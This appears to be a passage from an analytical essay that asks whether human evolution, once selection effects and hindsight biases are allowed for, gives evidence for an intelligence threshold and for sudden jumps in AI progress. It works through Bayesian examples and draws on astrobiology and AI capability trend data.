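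A nearer deadline would have a stronger effect. Suppose a hominin lineage needs an improvement that takes 20 million years on average, but such lineages die out after 2 million years on average, and the chance of each event stays the same from year to year. About 9% of lineages will get the improvement before they die out, after an average wait of only 1.8 million years. Their descendants would think the improvement came easily, though ten similar lineages failed for each one that succeeded.

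A deadline changes when an improvement happens, but not how large it is. An improvement that makes an ape 5% better at solving problems does so whether it arrives after 2 million years or 20 million. So deadlines can make a rise in ability look faster than it typically would be, but they can't make a small improvement look large.

### Looking back from the starting line

Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). He adds that we filled this niche because we got there first, not because we are especially well adapted to it.

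The blog post *How intelligent are we?* (Technically Exists, 2018) argues for much the same view. Civilisation develops far faster than brains evolve. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, and evolution has had time for only the most minor changes since. If less intelligent ancestors could have started a civilisation, they would have done so, and it would have reached the modern stage long before evolution produced us. Anyone who lives in a civilisation should therefore expect to have roughly the minimum intelligence needed to start one.

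"Roughly" allows for some delay, since our species existed for nearly 300,000 years before it took up farming. But even if people were clever enough from the start, they could not have evolved far past the minimum in that time. At the average rate of the previous two million years, their brains would have grown by only about 16%, but human brains are now smaller than in the Pleistocene.

Technically Exists concludes that minds could be much more intelligent than ours. The same argument applies to how we see the past. Suppose ability rises by a steady 1% every 100,000 years, and that once it reaches a certain level, knowledge doubles every 1,000 years. After 12,000 years, knowledge has grown about 4,000-fold and ability by about 0.1%. A historian would see a long flat record with a sudden rise at the end, however gradually her ancestors reached that level. Nobody could have written this history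 before the rise, because learning about fossils and evolution requires much accumulated knowledge.

The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement points out that hominins took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to cover the rest, and warns that AI could also change suddenly after long, slow progress. But every species that reaches its moon will have a similar record, whether or not crossing a threshold in brain development made the journey possible.

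The level at which knowledge starts to accumulate is itself a threshold, but it may be a threshold for societies rather than for individual minds. Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the great leap in science and technology came through culture, between early humans and people today, rather than soon after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Early humans presumably had much the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, but nobody could teach it to them. Language models are trained on much of what people have written, so they don't have to wait for a culture to start accumulating knowledge.

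Vinding also argues that going from no science to some science can happen only once, so AI can't repeat it. This claim is harder to establish, because a species that completely lacks an ability may not know the ability exists.

### Choosing the measure afterwards

People usually judge how far they are ahead of other animals by things like science and engineering. Their lead would look smaller on tests that favor chimpanzees. Vinding notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, meaning they are better at holding information in mind for a short time. They also apparently beat people at some video games, including ones with complex mazes.

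AI Impacts suggests judging humans by what evolution was selecting for, which it describes as the short-term ability to prosper physically and socially. By that standard, it isn't clear that humans outdid earlier hominins by more than those hominins outdid less well-adapted animals. Before farming there were fewer than ten million people, which is not a remarkable number for a mammal.

A new thing nearly always looks like a leap on some measure. AI Impacts gives the example of the first aeroplane, which was 40 feet wide when no narrower aeroplanes had come before it, though it didn't fly far, fast or high. AI Impacts argues that if a leap matters, it should also show up on some broader measure that had already been improving.

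Observers can't choose just any measure, since a species has to be good at reasoning to ask the question. But this also creates a bias, because a species that comes first on some measure will usually have relatives that do much worse on it, just as the tallest person in a country usually has shorter siblings.

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the units used to measure it. Chess players have Elo ratings, and every 400-point difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. Vinding gives a novice a rating of about 800, and computers took more than four decades to get from beating novices to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They gained some 2,000 points, or about 50 a year. If progress had been perfectly steady, their results against a champion of fixed strength would have been as follows:

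| Years before matching the champion | Points behind | Computer's expected share of the points in a match |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2,000 | 0.001% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 800 | 1% |
| 8 | 400 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Someone who followed only the machines' ratings would see a straight line, while someone who followed only their matches against the champion would see almost nothing for 24 years and then a rapid rise. Counting how much science a species has done is like counting wins against the champion, because any ability too low to succeed counts as zero.

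### An example with assumed numbers

Suppose observers would see a sudden-looking record with probability 0.9 if intelligence has a threshold. If it has no threshold, suppose the probability is 0.05 when we ignore the biases described above and 0.3 when we account for them. The likelihood ratio in favour of a threshold is then 0.9/0.05 = 18 if we ignore the biases, but only 0.9/0.3 = 3 if we don't.

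The biases don't have to be strong to make this difference. The probability rises from 0.05 to 0.3 if there is a 26% chance that a gradual history will look sudden to the observers at the end of it. The next table varies that chance and keeps the other assumptions the same. The last column is for someone who starts with a 20% probability that there is a threshold.

| Chance that a gradual history looks sudden | Probability of a sudden-looking record without a threshold | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a threshold afterwards |
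|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 18 | 82% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 6 | 61% |
| 26% | 0.30 | 3 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 1.0 | 20% |

Even a 10% chance cuts the ratio by about two-thirds. The figure of 18 is fragile because it depends on a sudden-looking record being very rare without a threshold. Changing the 0.9 has less effect, since reducing it to 0.6 lowers the ratios from 18 and 3 to 12 and 2.

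The result also depends on what we count as the record. If the record is that technology advanced rapidly shortly before anyone studied the matter, nearly all observers would find the same, so the ratio is about 1. If the record is that brains tripled in size within a few million years, the biases explain much less of it, because observers could have evolved from a lineage whose brains grew slowly for 100 million years. People who argue from human origins often switch between these two descriptions.

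Changing selection pressures, as in Christiano's reply, could also produce a sudden record without a threshold. If they had a 50% chance of causing a real jump without one, that alone would reduce the ratio from 18 to 1.8. Adding a 26% chance that a gradual history looks sudden would raise the probability of a sudden record without a threshold to 0.63 and lower the ratio to 1.4.

Applying the two discounts separately would be a mistake, because once changing selection pressures have made sudden histories common, there are fewer gradual ones left for the biases to distort. Dividing 18 by ten for the selection pressures and then by six for the biases would give 0.3, which would make a sudden-looking history evidence against a threshold.

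### What the biases leave unexplained

A defender of the threshold can reply that the selection effect explains why some capable species exists, but not why a close relative with about a third of its brain volume achieves so little intellectually. We could have existed even if chimpanzees could do simple arithmetic and a little engineering. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky says that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output. If output rose in proportion to brain volume, three or four chimpanzees should be able to match one human.

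This is a good reply, and a reason to put the probability without a threshold at about 0.3 instead of 0.9. But the comparison with chimpanzees has its own biases. The species closest to us in intelligence are extinct, which makes a wide gap more likely, though it doesn't explain why the gap is as wide as it is.

Shulman and Bostrom mention that a capable species might not displace its rivals if it can't handle objects well enough to make technology, and they name whales and dolphins as possible examples. Such a species could have a nearly human mind without competing with us for the same niche. We know of none, which is some evidence that minds just below ours are uncommon. A threshold would explain that, but so would a hard step between chimpanzee-level and human-level intelligence, which Shulman lists among the possibilities that animal intelligence leaves open. Minds like ours could be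 rare because they are hard to evolve, even if they improve gradually once the right design has evolved.

Yudkowsky's comparison also credits the individual human with the benefits of culture. A thousand people living 100,000 years ago could not have matched the output of one modern physicist, although their brains were at least as large. A fairer test would compare chimpanzees with people who had learned very little from others, on tasks that researchers chose before seeing the results. AI Impacts lists it as an open question whether individual humans are radically better than apes on particular measures of cognitive ability, and whether evolution could have been selecting for those abilities indirectly. If people were far ahead on most such tests, hindsight in choosing the tasks could not explain the gap, and the results would be much stronger evidence for a threshold than a ratio of 3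 is.

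## How far one case should move a forecast

Suppose you have no idea what share of planets with life produce human-level intelligence, so you treat every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Your average estimate is 50%. Astronomers then pick one such planet at random and find intelligence there. A share of 90% makes this result nine times as probable as a share of 10% does, so each share gains credibility in proportion to its size. Your new average is

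$$\int_0^1 p\cdot 2p\,dp=\frac{2}{3}.$$

This is the simplest case of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an estimate of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ trials. A second success would raise the estimate to 3/4, and ten in a row would bring it to 11/12.

But nobody picked the Earth at random. If observers can only find a success, they were certain to find one whatever the true share is, so the estimate stays at 1/2. This is our position under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with evolved observers as the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we may move to 2/3.

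The effect of a random pick also depends on where you start.

| Belief before the observation | Average before | After one randomly picked success | If only successes are observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every share equally likely | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Extra weight on shares near 0 and 100% (the "Jeffreys prior") | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Every factor of ten from $10^{-1000}$ to 1 equally likely | 0.04% | 50% | 0.04% |

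Someone with the beliefs in the last row starts out 99.4% sure that fewer than one planet in a million succeeds. If one planet picked at random then succeeded, that probability would fall to one in a million. So one case can be overwhelming evidence against extreme pessimism, provided that it could have turned out otherwise.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) shows how one case can also mislead someone who reasons correctly. Alice has spent her life in a prison cell. She knows that Wales and the United States exist, and that she was born in Wales, but not how many people live in either. If she began by treating every split of their combined population as equally likely, she should now be 75% confident that Wales has more people. In fact, the United States has about a hundred times as many. The same method would lead most people in the two countries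 to the right answer, but Alice can't tell that she is an exception.

Their method gives much the same result as SSA when applied to life in the universe. Alice's existence is evidence only against theories under which there would probably be no observers at all.

### One date

The date of our arrival adds a little evidence. Among planets that complete $N$ hard steps within their habitable window, the share that finish by a fraction $x$ of the window is $x^N$, so the likelihood of finishing at about that point is $Nx^{N-1}$. If we arrived 80% of the way through, the likelihoods for different values of $N$ compare as follows.

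| Hard steps | Likelihood relative to one step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 or 5 | 2.05 |
| 8 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 0.3 |

The best-fitting numbers of hard steps, four and five, have only about twice the likelihood of one. Simpson (2016), in *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life*, asked whether that justifies the more complicated model. He used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a model by how well it fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable number. Lower scores are better, and one hard step scored 5.66, against 6.23 for a model with an adjustable number of steps. The penalty is equivalent to dividing the likelihood by 2.72, which reduces the adjustable model's likelihood from 2.05 times that of the one-step model to 0.75 times.

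This shows only that a single date can't justify even one adjustable number, not that there was one step. A Bayesian calculation gives a similarly weak result. If every number of steps from 1 to 10 was equally likely beforehand, the date lowers the probability of a single step from 10% to 6%. Under the other prior that Simpson tried, which gives $N$ steps a weight of $1/N$, the probability falls from 34% to 22%, and one is still the most probable number.

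The date also fits a model with no hard steps. Suppose observers always take 4 billion years to evolve and few planets stay habitable for long. Most observers will then live on planets that stay habitable only slightly longer than necessary. If planets become 64 times rarer with each doubling of the habitable period, the average observer's planet stays habitable for 5 billion years, much like ours.

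Simpson suggests that evolution is slow because organisms must grow from microbes into animals large enough to have complex brains. In his fit to the fossil record, the largest organism's mass doubles every 55 million years, so an increase of 16 orders of magnitude takes about 2.9 billion years. But he notes that the blue whale's lineage grew a thousandfold in 50 million years, and at that pace the whole increase would take under 300 million. He considers the whale exceptional, but its case still suggests that something other than growth itself was causing the delay.

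### Early life and late intelligence

Researchers have tried hardest to learn from a single case when studying abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter. Life appeared early in the Earth's history, but this may be only weak evidence that it starts easily. If evolution takes billions of years to get from microbes to scientists, then scientists can exist only where life started early.

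In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011), Spiegel and Turner measured how much evidence is left after allowing for this. They assumed that life starts at a constant rate once a planet is ready. An early start is nearly certain if the rate is high, but if the rate is very low, the start could fall anywhere in the period that leaves enough time for observers to evolve. The likelihood ratio is therefore about the length of that period divided by the time life actually took. In their optimistic version, life had 3 billion years to start and took at most 0.2 billion, a ratio of 15. In their conservative versions, the figures are 0.9 and 0.8 billion years, and the ratio is 1.1.

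The choice of prior mattered more than the data. Treating every rate up to a maximum as equally likely almost guarantees the conclusion that life starts easily, because nearly all the rates in that range are high, while treating every average waiting time as equally likely almost guarantees the opposite. Spiegel and Turner found that an earlier analysis had concluded that life is probably common because it implicitly treated all rates as equally likely.

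They preferred to give equal weight to every factor of ten in the rate. If the rate can range from one per trillion years to one per million years, the optimistic dates leave a 12% probability that it is below one per billion years. That result depends on the lower limit too. If the lower limit is instead a rate at which life would start about once in the observable universe, the probability is nearly 40%.

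Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tried to avoid the choice of prior by comparing only extreme hypotheses. He also treated the time that intelligence takes to evolve as unknown. Let $T$ be the habitable window and $t$ the time between its opening and the earliest sign of life. If life and intelligence were both hard steps, their dates are like two random points in the window, and the probability of dates like ours is $2t^2/T^2$. If life was easy and only intelligence was hard, there is one random date, and the probability is $t/T$. Dividing gives a likelihood ratio of

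$$\frac{t/T}{2t^2/T^2}=\frac{T}{2t}$$

in favour of easy life. If intelligence was easier than this, the ratio is higher, so the formula gives a minimum.

In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, Kipping (2025) reapplied the formula after Moody and colleagues dated the common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. The table uses Kipping's window of 5.3 billion years, which began when the oceans formed 4.4 billion years ago.

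| Earliest sign of life | Age (billion years) | Minimum ratio for easy life |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed microfossils | 3.465 | 2.8 |
| Layered structures in Greenland rock | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Carbon in a zircon crystal (disputed) | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Common ancestor, from genetic dating | 4.2 | 13 |

Evidence is commonly called strong when the ratio passes 10. Using the 4.2-billion-year date, Kipping found that the ratio stayed above 10 however long the biosphere has left, and even if an unknown civilisation had existed 350 million years ago. The ratio is more sensitive to the genetic dating, and falls to about 8.4 if the ancestor lived 4.09 billion years ago, the youngest age that Moody and colleagues allow. Kipping warns that the date may prove wrong, and that planets like the early Earth could be very rare even if life starts on them easily.

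Such calculations disagree partly because they use different facts as evidence. Brewer and colleagues work through an example in which life took 0.5 billion years to start, we live 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the window lasts 10 billion years. If the early start is the only evidence, the best-fitting rate is about 3.3 times as likely as a very low one. Adding the fact that observers had appeared by now raises the ratio to about 7.4. Both ratios are correct, but anyone whose prior already accounts for the present date must use the lower one to avoid counting the date twice.

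*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) reaches a ratio above 10 by rejecting the selection effect. It argues that life on Earth is old evidence, which we should assess as if life had not yet begun. On this view, the Earth was then an ordinary lifeless planet, and so a fair sample of such planets. But every patient who answered the telephone survey was also an ordinary patient before the operation. The survey was biased because of how the caller found them afterwards, and the Earth is a biased sample for the same reason.

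These results concern the origin of the first cell, a step that AI developers don't have to repeat. For intelligence, Kipping found odds of only 3 to 2 that it is rare. That figure is easy to misread because it compares extremely slow evolution of intelligence with an average over all possible rates, including the slow ones. Someone who gave these two hypotheses even odds would move to 60% for the first. The method therefore provides almost no evidence about the evolution of intelligence, the step that matters here, though it may provide strong evidence about the first cell.

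### Why more cases are hard to find

Spiegel and Turner point out that a second, independent origin of life, on Earth or elsewhere in the galaxy, would be free of the selection effect. We know of no second origin of human-level intelligence, and the available substitutes have two weaknesses.

Related species are not independent cases. All of the more than 6,000 living mammal species feed their young on milk and have three small bones in each middle ear. They inherited both traits from common ancestors, so the association may reflect a single coincidence rather than 6,000 separate pieces of evidence that the traits are linked. In 2015 the biologists Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn warned that widely used statistical tests can show a strong correlation between two traits even when each evolved only once.

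The same is true of hominins, and a standard formula shows how quickly shared ancestry reduces a sample. If $n$ cases have a correlation of $r$ with one another, their average is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent cases. Ten lineages with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8, and a thousand are still worth slightly less than 2. The correlation for intelligence is unknown, but it must be much higher between two kinds of hominin than between an octopus and a crow.

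One could instead enlarge the sample with other major transitions, such as the eukaryotic cell, the first animals and the first land plants. These are further apart, but it isn't clear that they are cases of the same thing. If four of five transitions turned out to be gradual, that would be evidence about the sixth only if something common to all of them controls how fast they happen. The merger of two microbes and the growth of a primate's brain have little in common except that biologists consider both important. A forecaster therefore has to choose between one case that is clearly relevant and several that may not be.

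### Carrying the evidence over to AI

Even if we perfectly understood a transition in our ancestors, it would still be a transition in apes. Suppose a forecaster begins with a 10% probability that AI will make a sharp jump on the way to human level. She gives the human case a likelihood ratio of 3, the figure obtained after allowing for hindsight. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%.

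This assumes that what happened in hominins bears on what will happen in AI. If she thinks there is only a 30% chance that it does, she should move to 25% in that case and stay at 10% otherwise:

$$0.3\times25\%+0.7\times10\%=14.5\%.$$

Doubt about relevance reduces the ratio from 3 to an effective value of about 1.5. The next table shows the results under other assumptions, all starting from 10%.

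| Chance that the analogy applies | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 18 | Certain proof of a threshold in apes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5% | 16% | 19% |
| 30% | 14.5% | 27% | 37% |
| 60% | 19% | 44% | 64% |
| 100% | 25% | 67% | 100% |

The last column assumes that, where the analogy applies, a threshold in apes guarantees one in AI. Even then, someone with 30% confidence in the analogy can't get beyond 37%. More fossils can move her along that row, but only an argument about AI can change her confidence in the analogy. The 30% is an illustration, and people who have studied the question would choose very different figures. Those who expect developers to select steadily for usefulness will put it lower than those who think general ability needs one missing ingredient.

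### What other technologies and AI itself suggest

The 10% starting point needs its own basis, and the history of technology is the obvious one. Grace counted ten clear discontinuities in 37 trends, which allows a rough estimate. If the trends covered a century each on average, which is only a guess, there was one discontinuity for every 370 years of trend, or about a 3% chance per decade on any particular measure. The true rate is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities. But AI progress has many measures. With 20 independent ones, the chance of a jump on at least one of them in a decade would be about 40%, so a forecast of "a jump" means little unless it specifies the measure.

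*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why jumps are uncommon. Most technologies combine many small inventions, and leaving some out usually makes the result only slightly worse. Guns, for example, were at first inferior to crossbows and improved over centuries. The essay describes two kinds of exception. When few people are working on a problem, as with powered flight, a small team can make several breakthroughs in quick succession. Jumps can also happen when a device does nothing until all its parts are in place, as with nuclear weapons. The essay concludes that jumps need a specific reason, but that there is no "colossal burden of proof" against them.

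Its nuclear example includes the mistaken claim that a uranium bomb would have been useless without calculations of how a sphere implodes. The uranium bomb of 1945 fired one piece of uranium into another and didn't use implosion. But a chain reaction does need a minimum amount of material, so the example still illustrates the point.

The essay compares human evolution with flight, because selection for general intelligence may have been weak until a late burst. Neglect of that kind can't explain a future jump in AI, which now attracts enormous effort. For the human case to suggest such a jump, it would have to resemble the bomb, with intelligence doing little until its last component arrives.

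AI Impacts considers two arguments of this sort and finds both weak. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, which somebody could find in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps were still rare. The other is that our brains differ from those of apes mainly in size, so adding hardware to an AI system might bring outsized gains. But if it did, developers would have noticed and would already be using a great deal of hardware, so they could add little more to produce a late jump.

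Records of AI progress are the most direct evidence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

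Both records show faster growth, which isn't the same as a jump. On AI Impacts' measure, a ten-year discontinuity in METR's series would require one system to have a time horizon about 400,000 times as long as predicted by the trend of doubling every 196 days. A year of growth at the faster pace puts the series only about 14 months ahead of that trend. Progress could therefore transform the world within a few years without a discontinuity of this size. How much warning there will be depends on the growth rate as well as the chance of a jump.

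The records have limits. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that are easy to check. In 2026, METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. An index of test scores covers only the abilities people have chosen to test.

A smooth record is also weaker evidence against a future jump than it seems. Suppose 30 major systems have appeared without a jump, and that before seeing them you considered every value for the probability of a jump per system equally likely. The rule of succession then gives a 3% chance that the next system makes a jump, but a 49% chance that at least one of the next 30 does. Someone who believes in a threshold also expects smooth progress until AI reaches it, so for her the record so far has a likelihood ratio close to 1, unless AI has already passed the point where she expected the threshold.

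If the forecaster instead thinks that AI's record is half as likely to be this smooth when a jump lies ahead as when none does, her 14.5% falls to about 8%, below where she started. A modest conclusion from AI's own history is therefore enough to outweigh what she learned from human evolution.

### What one case can prove

A single case can still refute a claim that something is impossible or never happens. One bird shows that something heavier than air can fly, and one human brain shows that a physical object can do mathematics, however unlikely it was to evolve. Likewise, the first transatlantic telegraph cable shows that technology sometimes advances in jumps.

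One case can also establish more than possibility when we already know that cases of its kind are alike. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of copper has good reason to expect the same of every other sample. She would not have the same reason to expect everyone to be as tall as the first person she measured. Her confidence about copper comes from earlier experience with other elements, where samples of the same element melted at the same temperature.

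Nobody has comparable experience with the origins of intelligence. If evolved species usually reached science at about the same speed, one well-documented history would be almost as useful as a hundred. But we would need at least one more history to find out whether they do.
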